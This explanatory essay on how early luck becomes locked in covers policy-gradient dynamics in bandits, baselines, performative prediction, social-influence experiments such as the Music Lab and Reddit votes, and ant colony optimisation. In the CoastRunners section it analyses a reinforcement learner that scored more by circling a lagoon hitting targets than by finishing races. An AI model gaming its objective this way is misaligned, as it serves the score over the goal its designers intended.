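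When the three outcomes start at 40%, 30% and 30%, the ratio of the two good outcomes rises from 1.33 to 2 after about 26 units of time, to 10 after about 2,200, and to 100 after about 240,000. With a step size of 0.01, one unit is 100 training steps. The small early lead lasts forever, as Sinha and colleagues expect, but it grows far more slowly than exponentially.

With the exact softmax gradient, an early lead over a better outcome does not last. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5%, and rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The best outcome's update is 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007 and the second-best's is 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036, so the second-best at first extends its lead. But as the worst outcome disappears, the average reward rises above 0.9, which gives the second-best a negative advantage, and the best outcome overtakes it. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*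 (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) cites a general proof that the exact softmax gradient leads to the best outcome when there is a single best one, although it can stay on a plateau for a very long time.

Collapse can also happen without the multiplier. Natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step to account for how strongly it changes the probabilities, has no multiplier in its exact form. It adds a multiple of $r_i$ to each $z_i$, so the logarithm of $p_i/p_j$ changes at a rate proportional to $r_i - r_j$. Equally good outcomes therefore keep their probability ratio, while a better one takes over exponentially fast. In their abstract, Sinha and colleagues attribute this behaviour to expected-return training in general, but their own formula for the softmax gradient does not produce it.

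They also argue that regularisation, such as a bonus for the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness), merely opposes the collapse, but in the bandit problem this bonus changes which policy is best. If the designer adds $\tau$ times the entropy to the average reward, the best policy has $p_i$ proportional to $e^{r_i/\tau}$, so actions with equal rewards get equal probabilities. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the objective is expected return alone.

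### Collapse through sampling noise

When all rewards are equal, any collapse must come from chance. In practice, a learner estimates the gradient from sampled outcomes. Suppose there are two outcomes and both always earn a reward of 1. In the plain version of the algorithm, sampling one of them raises its logit by $\eta(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability and $\eta$ is the step size, and lowers the other's by the same amount. The average change is zero, but every step makes the outcome just sampled more likely.

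The difference $z_1 - z_2$ therefore wanders at random. For small steps, the average number of samples before it first reaches a distance $L$ from an even start is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\eta^2}\left(\frac{L^2}{2} + \cosh L - 1\right).$$

With a step size of 0.1, one outcome reaches a probability of 90% after about 600 samples on average, and 99% after about 5,900. Halving the step size quadruples both numbers of samples.

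Even so, the policy does not lock in to one outcome. The difference has no average drift, its steps are bounded, and it cannot settle at any finite value because the steps there do not shrink to zero. A standard theorem about such processes implies that the difference crosses every level in both directions infinitely often. The policy therefore concentrates on one outcome for a long period, then eventually moves to the other. A training run of ordinary length may end during one of these periods.

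Subtracting 1 from every reward would remove this noise. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method for language models, does something similar by scoring each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. If all the answers get the same reward, none has an advantage. But when a group also contains worse answers, chance matters again, because whichever good answer is sampled more often receives more total credit.

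### Dividing reward by probability

Sinha and colleagues propose to divide an outcome's reward by its probability, a correction they call inverse probability scaling. The average scaled reward is then $\sum_k p_k (r_k/p_k) = \sum_k r_k$, which we can call $R$. Putting the scaled reward into the softmax update gives

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\left(\frac{r_i}{p_i} - R\right) = r_i - p_i R.$$

The algorithm must treat the probability in the denominator as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the probabilities would cancel and leave a constant, which can't be optimised.

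The update is zero when $p_i = r_i/R$, so at the stationary point each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Two outcomes with equal rewards get equal probabilities, and if one moves ahead, the term $-p_i R$ pulls it back. If no reward is negative and at least one is positive, the exact dynamics reach this point from any start, so early luck has no lasting effect. This happens because the update equals $R$ times the gap between the target probability and the current one, so following it steadily descends a bowl-shaped function with its minimum at the target.

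But the learner no longer maximises reward. If one excellent answer earns 1 and each of 1,000 poor answers earns 0.01, the poor answers together receive 91% of the probability. The result also depends on where the reward scale starts. Rewards of 1, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, but adding 1 to each reward changes them to 40%, 40% and 20%. An ordinary policy gradient has the same optimum in both cases.

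Nobody knows the exact probability of each outcome for a language model, so Sinha and colleagues estimate it within GRPO from the outcome's frequency in a group of sampled answers. They report wider coverage of valid answers in their experiments. The estimate cannot correct for an outcome that is missing from the group. With 16 answers per group, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in about 1.6% of groups, and on average it receives at most 1.6% of the credit that the exact formula would give it. The method is therefore better at protecting outcomes that are still fairly common than at reviving those that have almost disappeared. It also leaves the reward $r_i$ unchanged, so it cannot remove inflation that a measurement loop has already added.

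### Settling for ever on a worse action

Sampling can also make a learner settle permanently on an inferior action. This can happen with natural policy gradient, although its exact form is fast and reliable. Since the learner sees the reward of only one action at a time, it divides that reward by the action's probability to make its estimate correct on average. Each time it tries an action with a positive reward, the score used to compute that action's probability rises by at least a fixed amount. If the learner happens to keep repeating such an action, the chance of choosing any other falls exponentially.

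*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) analyses a case with two actions that earn rewards of 1 and 0. The learner subtracts a baseline, or reference value, from each reward before updating. With a baseline of −1, the rewards count as 2 and 1, so choosing even the worse action makes it more likely to be chosen again. With equal starting probabilities and a step size of 1, the learner has a 50% chance of choosing the worse action on the first trial. If it keeps choosing that action, the probability rises to 88%, 96% and 98% on the next three trials. Multiplying these probabilities over an infinite sequence of trials shows that the learner never tries the better action in about 41% of runs.

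Their simulations used 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The learner settled on the worse action in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

Mei and colleagues extend the result to any number of actions. With positive rewards and no baseline, sampled natural policy gradient has a nonzero chance of settling on any action, however poor. They assume that each action's reward is fixed and noise-free, so the failure comes from trying too few actions rather than from misjudging a reward.

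Algorithms can be compared by their committal rate, which describes how quickly a learner would stop choosing other actions if it sampled the same action forever. If the chance of choosing anything else shrinks like $1/t^{\kappa}$, the committal rate for that action is $\kappa$. The probability of repeating the action forever is the product of the probabilities of choosing it at each step, and this product is above zero only if the chances of choosing something else have a finite sum. The sum of $1/t^{\kappa}$ is finite only when $\kappa > 1$, so a learner has a positive probability of repeating an action forever only if its committal rate for that action is above 1. Whether a sum was finite also separated monopoly from sharing in the urn models.

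The rate $\kappa$ is infinite for natural policy gradient. It is exactly 1 for the plain softmax gradient, because the factor $1-p$ shortens the steps as an action comes to dominate. A learner can find the best action with certainty only if $\kappa$ is at most 1 for every worse action. This condition is not sufficient, since an algorithm that never updates has a rate of 0 and learns nothing.

This creates a trade-off between speed and certainty. Mei and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of algorithms with no outside information about which action is best, a learner can either be certain to reach the best action or have a chance of converging faster than $1/t$, but not both. They suggest that this is one reason practical methods related to natural policy gradient give such different results with different random seeds. This is plausible, but their theorems leave out some features of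 those methods, such as limits on the size of each update.

Their remedy is to run several learners independently and keep the best. If each learner fails 20% of the time, all five in a group fail only about three times in 10,000. This works if a higher reward indicates a better action. It would not help with the two ads, because their score includes the boost.

### The role of the baseline

A baseline has no effect on an exact gradient, because subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, but it determines the direction of each step in a sampled gradient. When the baseline is low, most actions appear better than expected, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just tried, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. Most trials with a high baseline make the sampled action less likely, which slows learning but keeps the learner trying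 other actions.

Chung and colleagues show that reducing the variance of the updates, the usual reason for choosing a baseline, can be the wrong target. Their example has three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and initial probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. The baseline with the lowest variance can lie below 0.7. Each trial of the second-best action then makes that action more likely, and some runs settle on it permanently. Raising this baseline by 0.5 increases the variance as much as lowering it by 0.5, but all 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some of the 15 with the lower one ended at the wrong action.

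Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 would guarantee success here, because trying the best action would raise its probability and trying either of the other two would lower that action's probability. But to choose such a baseline, the designer must already know roughly what the two best actions are worth.

A more practical solution is to pick actions with a different policy from the one being trained, and to correct for the difference with inverse probability weights. Chung and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient then converges to a unique best action with any bounded baseline, as long as the smallest probability of trying an action, $\epsilon_t$, stays large enough that $t\,\epsilon_t^2$ grows without limit. Trying every action at least 1% of the time satisfies this condition, and so does a minimum probability that shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$.

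### When the best action is certain to win

In *Small steps no more*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) prove that even without such help, the plain softmax gradient reaches the best action in the long run with probability one. This holds at any constant step size, if no two actions have the same average reward. Earlier proofs required very small steps. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to learners that compute their numbers $z_i$ from features of the actions, under certain conditions on those features.

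The theorem does not limit how long convergence can take. *Small steps no more* reports simulations with four actions whose average rewards are 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. The older theory would have required a step size below about 0.00007. With step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs quickly approached the best action. With a step size of 100, one run in ten was still stuck after a million steps, and with 1,000, three were. The theorem implies that the stuck runs would eventually recover, but if training ends at a million steps, the effect of their early luck is permanent.

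Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, shows how small the steps must be to avoid such delays. The analysis replaces the separate training steps with a continuous process. With $\Delta$ for the gap between the two best average rewards and $n$ for the length of training, a sufficient condition is

$$\eta \le \frac{\Delta^2}{8\log(2n^2)}.$$

The total loss compared with always choosing the best action then grows only with the logarithm of $n$, for a given step size and number of actions. For a gap of 0.1 and a million steps, the limit on the step size is about 0.00004. With only two actions, any step size below the gap, here 0.1, is small enough.

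Extra bad actions can widen the gap between good ones. Lattimore constructs a case with two almost equally good actions and many much worse ones. As the bad actions lose probability, both good ones gain it, but unless the step size is very small, one gains much more than the other. By the time the bad actions have negligible probability, the learner has effectively chosen between the good ones at random. This is a noisy version of the three-outcome calculation, in which one of two equally good outcomes could extend its lead over the other only while a worse outcome remained.

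If the learner settles on the slightly worse action, it may keep choosing it throughout a very long training run. The loss at each step is only $\Delta$, so here too luck lasts most easily where it does the least harm. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore proves a similar safe limit on step size for discrete steps. The proof that larger steps can fail applies only to the continuous version, although a large difference between the discrete and continuous versions would be surprising.

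### Retraining on data the model has changed

A bandit learner affects which rewards it sees but not what the actions are worth, whereas a deployed predictive model can also change the behaviour it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies repeated retraining when this happens. In each round, a designer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, and fits the next model to them as if deploying it would not change behaviour again.

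Their condition for convergence uses three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how strongly the slope of the training error responds to changes in the data or the model. The curvature $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best fit. Retraining converges to a single stable point from any start if

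$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma < 1$, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most this ratio, so the effect of an unlucky start fades exponentially. Otherwise, retraining may fail to converge.

For example, suppose a news site predicts that readers will click an article with probability $\theta$, and displays the article more prominently when $\theta$ is higher. The actual click rate is $0.3 + 0.5\,\theta$. With squared error, $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, so the sensitivity of 0.5 satisfies the condition. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining gives 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, up to 0.6. Starting from 1, it gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on, down to the same 0.6. The loop doubles the click rate from 0.3 to 0.6, but the final rate doesn't depend on the starting prediction.

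A stable point is a model that fits the data it produces. It may not have the lowest error once we count each model's effect on the data. At the stable prediction of 0.6, the average squared error is 0.24. If the site always predicted 1, readers would click 80% of the time and the error would be only 0.20. The prediction of 1 is wrong about the click rate, but it makes readers' behaviour easier to predict. Retraining never reaches this model, because each round treats the latest data as given. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the best model are close together if the sensitivity is low. Even the best model only minimises prediction error, which may have little to do with whether the article deserved its place.

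The theorem does not cover the two ads. When their measured click rates are almost equal, a tiny change in the estimates decides which ad gets large type, and that ad's click rate doubles. No finite sensitivity can describe this jump. Gradual promotion would avoid the jump, but if the response is steep enough, there can still be several stable points, and an early accident can decide which one the system reaches.

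### The CoastRunners boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learner that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress towards the finish. The learner found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the learner scored on average 20% more than human players.

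This is clearly reward hacking, but it is less clear that a self-amplifying loop caused it. Hitting one target does not increase the value of the next, so the score itself is not self-amplifying. A loop could still have arisen through sampling. Perhaps the boat circled by accident early in training and earned points, so it circled more often and then reached the finish too rarely to learn the value of finishing. Alternatively, the flaw in the score may have been enough by itself, and any good optimiser would have learned to circle in the lagoon.

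The scores support the fixed-flaw explanation. According to OpenAI, circling earned more than a player could get by completing the course normally, so a learner that fully understood both strategies would still have chosen to circle. The boat may have discovered the lagoon by accident, but leaving it to finish the course normally would have earned fewer points.

Training the agent repeatedly from different random starts would provide some evidence. If some boats circled and others raced to the finish, early luck must have mattered. Even if every boat circled, a sampling loop would remain possible, because the lagoon may be easier to reach by accident than the finish line. The post describes one agent's behaviour and reports no such comparison.

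A better test would be to add a bonus that makes finishing worth more than circling, then continue training the boat that already circles. If it switched to racing, the original score was the reason it had stayed in the lagoon. If it kept circling while new boats learned to finish, the cause would now be its own training history. Researchers could also start with a boat that finishes races, leave the original score in place, and make sure that the boat sometimes tries the lagoon. If the flaw is in the score itself, this boat should start circling too.

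Chung and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the version with the bonus. Their learner moved through a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the two nearer rooms and a goal worth 1 in the furthest. The far goal was still the most valuable after discounting for the longer journey. But learners with low baselines tended to get stuck on worse routes, and those with the lowest baseline reached no goal at all. The reward ranked the goals correctly, so the problem was in the learning process. More exploration is the natural remedy here, but in CoastRunners it would probably only have brought the boat to the lagoon sooner.

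## Randomised experiments on people

A comment with many early upvotes may collect more because readers follow the crowd, or because it is good and the first readers noticed. A single history may not show which explanation is right, so experimenters either run the same competition several times or assign early successes at random. With random assignment, those who receive an early success and those who don't have the same merit on average, so a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the early success.

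### The Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same competition between songs repeatedly. They built a website where visitors, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. The site randomly assigned about 1,400 visitors to an independent group and about 700 to each of eight "worlds". The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Visitors in each world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

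The researchers ran this experiment twice between October 2004 and March 2005, with 7,149 people and then 7,192. In the first experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a randomly ordered grid, so the counts were the only sign of popularity. In the second, each world listed its songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, and the difference was larger when the songs appeared in order of popularity.

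They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. Chance alone would produce some difference, since a world in the first experiment had only about 17 downloads per song. To allow for this, they randomly split the independent group into halves, each about the size of a world, and compared the two halves. They did this 1,000 times. The worlds differed from each other more than the halves did (p < 0.01 in both experiments), so visible popularity made success less predictable.

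The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Luck affected rank most for songs of middling quality.

The comparison between the two experiments is less secure than the comparisons within each, because participants were not randomly assigned to one experiment or the other. Women made up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second. However, each experiment had its own independent group, so the change in participants is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

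Researchers disagree about whether the luck would have lasted. Salganik and colleagues noted that inequality and unpredictability had become fairly stable, and expected little change with more participants. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and checked how closely each half followed the quality ranking. In the first experiment, the average rank correlation with quality rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.78 in the later half. Samples of the same size from the independent group gave 0.79 for the later half, so the effect of early luck on the ranking had almost disappeared.

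In the second experiment, where popular songs had better positions, the average correlation rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for the independent samples. In one of the eight worlds the correlation fell, and a song with little success elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that was the most popular in every other world. Van de Rijt concludes that the correction was nearly complete in both experiments, but this seems to overstate the correction in the second. The results are otherwise compatible, because market shares computed from all downloads still include the early ones after newer visitors begin to choose differently.

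The counts may also have helped visitors find good songs. The median visitor listened to only one song and downloaded none. The first visitors had no guidance and often missed the best songs, while later ones could start with songs that others had tried and liked.

### Turning the chart upside down

In a follow-up published in 2008, Salganik and Watts gave the worse songs a lead. They let two worlds run for a while and then secretly inverted the chart. The most popular song swapped download counts and chart positions with the least popular, the second swapped with the 47th, and so on through 24 pairs. New visitors then chose from the false chart.

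In 20 of these pairs, the inversion put the worse song ahead, judging by the choices of an independent group. According to van de Rijt, who reanalysed the data, the false counts at first brought the worse songs more downloads than their quality would have earned. But in every pair, the better song's share of new downloads was higher than its share of the displayed counts, so the false lead shrank. In most pairs, the better song also got more downloads over the whole period after the inversion. In the others, the worse song stayed ahead in total downloads, although van de Rijt reports that the latest visitors already preferred the better one.

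The inversion moved the top song to the bottom of the chart, so it had the furthest to climb. Among the second half of visitors after the inversion, it beat the former bottom song by 99 downloads to 58 in one world and by 75 to 74 in the other. Van de Rijt counts both results as a return to dominance, but 75 to 74 is practically a tie between the original chart's strongest and weakest songs. The experiment ended while the correction was still going on.

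### One random vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested a much smaller piece of luck. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments on a social news site one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote or no artificial vote when it was posted. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* puts the last group at 95,290, so about 6,000 comments received an artificial vote.

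A free upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment too, MIT News reports, and it raised the final score by 25% on average. It also made a very high score 30% more likely. Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway* gives a total of about 308,000 ratings, or three per comment. The 25% rise was therefore less than one extra vote on average, although the effect was still visible at the end.

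A downvote had no lasting effect on the average, because it led some readers to add downvotes and others to add upvotes that offset them. Only good luck lasted, which is the reverse of the hot stove effect. Bad luck faded because people kept reading the downvoted comments and could disagree with the downvote.

The artificial upvote could have worked by attracting a more generous set of voters or by changing people's opinions. The researchers observed the same users many times, so they could compare how each kind of user voted on comments with and without it. Taylor (2013) writes in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the researchers found little sign of a different set of voters, but did find that the proportion of upvotes changed within groups of users. Part of the effect was therefore a change of opinion. This part is a measurement loop, because past success raised the score a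 comment got from a given audience.

Upvotes led to more upvotes for comments on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT or general news, and nobody has a tested explanation for the difference. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, told MIT News that the kindness towards downvoted comments might be specific to a site with a generally positive tone.

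A similar experiment on the discussion site Reddit supports his caution. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, found that a random upvote raised the final score of posts by 11% but did not produce the same herding on comments. A random downvote lowered the score of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%, so readers did not correct it. This may be because votes on Reddit also affect where an item appears. If a downvote moves a comment down the page, fewer people see it and can upvote it, much as in the hot stove effect.

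The sample was large, at 93,019 posts according to Sieff (2017) in *Your (social media) votes matter*. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reports a mean score of about 32 for the upvoted posts, roughly 3 points above the control group. Even with a sample this large, the averages depend heavily on rare hits, and an upvote made a post 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000 or more. Delaying the artificial vote generally made no significant difference, which is surprising because early draws matter most in the urn models. Perhaps many posts had so few votes by then that a late vote was still one of the first.

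### Gifts of early success

Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, gave people larger and more varied successes on four websites. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, they donated money to 100 of 200 new projects that had no donors yet. On the product review site Epinions, they chose 305 new reviews that they considered very helpful and rated a random subset "very helpful". They also gave awards to some of 521 highly productive Wikipedia editors and added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 Change.org petitions.

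According to the paper's results, as quoted in *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014), 70% of the projects given a gift later attracted other donors, compared with 39% of those without one. Projects with a gift received an average of 2.49 later donations, and the others received 1.11. Two weeks after the experimental rating, the favoured reviews had 14.9 further positive ratings from other users, and the rest had 11.4. Editors who received an award also got more awards from their colleagues over the next month. In each case, the difference lasted until the end of the study. These counts exclude the researchers' own gifts.

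Larger initial gifts did not bring proportionally more success. In a second Kickstarter trial, the researchers gave each project nothing, 1% of its goal from one donor, or 4% from four donors. Of the projects in these groups, 32%, 74% and 87% respectively received later donations. Van de Rijt reports that projects with four initial donors attracted on average 8.2 times as many later donations as projects with none, but only 1.9 times as many as projects with one. The first donor therefore more than quadrupled later donations, while the next three together less than doubled them. On Epinions, reviews with four initial ratings did no better than reviews with one.

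The trial also found that the extra donations made no difference to how many projects reached their funding goal, which was presumably the outcome that mattered most to the projects' creators.

The petition result was the weakest. Petitions given the extra dozen signatures gained an average of 2.32 more afterwards, compared with 1.74 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.079). *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) reports a follow-up test with 400 closely matched petitions about economic inequality, which started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Not counting people who signed more than one, these petitions then gained an average of 0.47, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81 signatures respectively. The trend is statistically significant (p = 0.005) but tiny, since it took about 150 initial signatures to produce one more.

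The design isolated the effect of seeing a larger number. Even 59 signatures were too few to put a petition on the site's list of popular petitions, so the gift did not make it more prominent. A petition that reached such a list might benefit much more, but the experiment could not test that.

### Why a false lead tends to shrink

The gap between the lucky and unlucky Kickstarter projects grew, yet van de Rijt argues that social influence usually corrects its own errors. Both can be true, because a project's lead in donations can grow while its share of the total falls. Suppose one project starts with four donations and another with one, so the first has 80% of the total. If the first then gets 1.9 times as many new donations as the second, its lead grows, but it receives only 66% of the new donations, which pulls its share of the total below 80%.

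The urn models behave this way when reinforcement is weaker than proportional. If the chance of the next donation is proportional to $n^p$, where $n$ is the number of past donations, the Kickstarter figures imply $4^p = 1.9$, so $p$ is about 0.47, well below the monopoly threshold of 1. This estimate is rough because the projects did not compete in pairs and the difference between one and four donors was not statistically significant.

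Van de Rijt's general condition for lock-in is that the next person chooses the leading option with a probability at least equal to its share of past choices. This is the curve-and-diagonal test from the urn theorem. He applied it to earlier experiments, including some where people judged the length of lines, guessed which of two urns a ball came from, or tasted wine.

| Task | Share of earlier choices for the favoured option | Share of later choices for it |
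|---|---|---|
| Judging the length of lines | 100% | 37% |
| Guessing the urn, large majority for the wrong one | 90% | 77% |
| Guessing the urn, smaller majority for the wrong one | 64% | 57% |
| Signing petitions | 99% | 52% |
| Donating on Kickstarter | 80% | 66% |
| Rating two samples of the same wine | 100% | 66% |

Every response is below the signal. The rows that start at 100% are a weak test of this, because a single dissenter is enough to put the response below 100%, so the other rows are more informative.

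The urn-guessing task is an especially useful test because the theory of information cascades predicts lock-in there. Each participant saw one ball in private and heard all the earlier guesses. Once several people have agreed, it is rational to ignore one's own ball and copy them. If everyone does this, a wrong guess can continue forever. Participants earned money for correct guesses, but they still gave their own ball more weight than is rational under the theory. This made individual guesses worse but allowed the group to correct its mistakes.

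Clear differences in quality also limited how much popularity could help a bad option. In the wine experiment, the researchers had added vinegar to one sample. False ratings from earlier tasters placed it above a good wine, but only 17% of participants agreed.

None of these studies ran long enough to show a full recovery, so van de Rijt conducted a larger one with 5,068 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They answered seven questions with two options each, such as which wallpaper or which fictional election candidate they preferred. When people couldn't see others' choices, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option, A. In the main condition, people saw a running count of earlier choices, which began with at least 100 false choices for A and at most 9 for B. About half of the first 100 people chose A. As real choices diluted the false ones, support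 for A fell, and B ended with a majority on all seven questions.

The false start had little final effect. Over the whole experiment, A's share in the main condition was within about 5 percentage points of its share in the control group on every question. The options were deliberately close in appeal, which should have made lock-in easier.

### When popularity decides what people see

Another condition in the same experiment gave a different result. The system linked each new person to two people picked at random from the earlier choosers, including the fictional ones in the false starting count. If the two had chosen differently, the new person saw both options and could decide. If they had chosen the same option, the system automatically recorded that choice for the new person. A locked in on two of the seven questions, those about elections and environmental ideas.

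The mathematics explains why this rule is so much more dangerous than a visible count. Let $x$ be A's share of past choices and $c$ the chance that somebody who sees both options picks A. The chance that the next recorded choice is A is then

$$f(x) = x^2 + 2c\,x(1-x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x) - x = (2c-1)\,x(1-x).$$

If $c$ is exactly one half, the rule is Pólya's urn. If $c$ is higher, A's share tends to rise towards 100%, and if it is lower, B eventually wins. The people who got to choose picked A 53.6% of the time on the election question and 55.1% on the environmental one. With 550 people, chance could plausibly produce 53.6% even if the true figure were 50%, so lock-in is less certain for the election question than for the environmental one.

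On the other five questions, $c$ was between 35% and 43%, so B should eventually win, but that could take an extremely long time. Suppose A starts with 118 choices to B's 8, and $c$ stays at 42%. If everybody sees both options, B catches up with A after about 700 choices. If exposure follows popularity instead, the formula implies that catching up takes more than a billion choices, even though people's preferences are the same.

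Most of the experiments on people therefore test the milder kind of loop, in which visible counts and ratings influence people's judgement but still let them choose other options. The second Music Lab experiment went further by placing popular songs higher in the list, though visitors could still scroll to the bottom. In the exposure condition, popularity determined which options people could try, which resembles the ad system that ranks by total clicks.

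A system that optimises a score may lack the protection against early luck that human choosers provided. Visitors to the Music Lab had tastes that did not depend on the chart, so each new visitor added independent evidence. A program trained on clicks may have only data that its own earlier decisions helped to create. It can also favour the leading option far out of proportion to that option's success, and if a larger boost brings more clicks, training may increase the boost. The experiments used fixed rules for displaying options and lasted weeks or months, so their results could not show a boost growing in this way.

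These experiments also measured quality by what people chose without seeing others' choices. A recovery to that standard doesn't show whether the results meet a goal such as usefulness, which people may also miss when they choose on their own.

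## Experiments on search and routing algorithms

An ant at a fork has less information than a visitor to the Music Lab, because it mostly follows the scent of the ants before it. Programmers copied this behaviour in a family of search algorithms, which can get stuck on early choices in the same way. Researchers can rerun an algorithm as often as they like and change one rule at a time, so they have measured how much getting stuck worsens the results and how much particular remedies help.

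### Ants on a double bridge

In the double-bridge experiment, which goes back to *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989), an ant colony reaches its food over a bridge with two branches. *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) summarises results for a long branch twice the length of the short one. When both branches were open from the start, the colony settled on the short one in most of 14 runs. In another 18 runs, the short branch opened 30 minutes after the long one, and the colonies stayed on the long branch.

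Ants mark their path with pheromone, a scent that attracts other ants. Ants that take the short branch both ways return from the food first, so that branch normally gets more pheromone early on. Occasionally, ants happen to mark the long branch first, and the colony may then keep using it, even if both branches opened at the same time.

Deneubourg and his colleagues described an ant's choice with a formula that closely resembles the urn models. According to the overview *Ant colony optimization*, if $m_1$ ants have used the first branch and $m_2$ the second, the next ant takes the first with the probability

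$$p_1 = \frac{(m_1+k)^h}{(m_1+k)^h + (m_2+k)^h},$$

and the data fit well with $k$ about 20 and $h$ about 2. An exponent of 2 is well above the monopoly threshold of 1. The constant $k$ only delays the effect. If 6 of the first 10 ants took one branch, the next takes it with a probability of 54%, but after 600 of 1,000 the probability is 69%. Now suppose 200 ants have crossed the long branch before the short one opens. The next ant takes the short branch with a probability of 0.8%.

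This is a measurement loop because the scent measures how many ants have used a branch, not how long the branch is. The ad system that ranks by total clicks has a similar flaw, since it ignores the number of views. The branch that led early was clearly the worse option, though its lead came from the experimenters rather than luck.

Bonabeau and colleagues attribute the ants' persistence on the long branch to this species' long-lasting pheromone. If the scent there evaporated to the equivalent of only 30 crossings, the formula predicts that 14% of ants would take the new branch, and those ants could start to build a trail on it.

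Ants can also judge a path for themselves. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992), in *Trails and U-turns in the selection of a path by the ant*, studied another species, *Lasius niger*, whose colonies systematically chose the shorter of two paths. They compared mathematical models with the data and found that ants turning back midway contributed much more to this choice than ants marking the path in both directions. An ant that turns back on a long path adds evidence about the path's length, but the strength of the trail also affected how many ants turned back, so this evidence was not independent of other ants' behavior.

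### Artificial trails

Ant colony optimisation applies the same idea to problems such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In each round, a number of simulated ants each build a complete tour. An ant in city $i$ moves to an unvisited city $j$ with the probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\tau_{ij}^{\alpha}\,\eta_{ij}^{\beta}}{\sum_l \tau_{il}^{\alpha}\,\eta_{il}^{\beta}},$$

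where $\tau_{ij}$ is the strength of the trail on that link and $\eta_{ij}$ is one divided by its length. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each, and the sum covers all the cities the ant has yet to visit. In Ant System, the earliest algorithm of this kind, every ant then adds to the links it used:

$$\tau_{ij} \leftarrow \rho\,\tau_{ij} + \sum_{k} \frac{1}{L_k}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the old trail that survives evaporation. The sum is over the ants that used the link, and $L_k$ is the length of ant $k$'s tour. A link's trail gets stronger when the tours that use it are shorter, but also when more ants use it.

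An example with two routes shows how an early trail can stop the search. Route A has length 3 and route B has length 2. Ten ants travel in each round, half of each trail survives from one round to the next, $\alpha$ is 2, and the example omits the distance term. Both trails start at 1, and each ant adds 1/3 to A's trail or 1/2 to B's. By luck, 8 of the first 10 ants take A, the longer route. A split at least this favourable to A happens in about 5% of starts. In the next two rounds, the ants divide roughly in line with their probabilities.

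| Round | Ants on A | Ants on B | Trail on A | Trail on B | Chance that the next ant takes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 3.17 | 1.50 | 82% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 86% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 5.13 | 1.38 | 93% |

After the third round, there is a 42% chance that no ant ever takes B again. With $\alpha = 2$, A's lead tends to grow once its trail is more than 1.5 times as strong as B's, as with the two ads. With $\alpha = 1$, A's lead would shrink on average.

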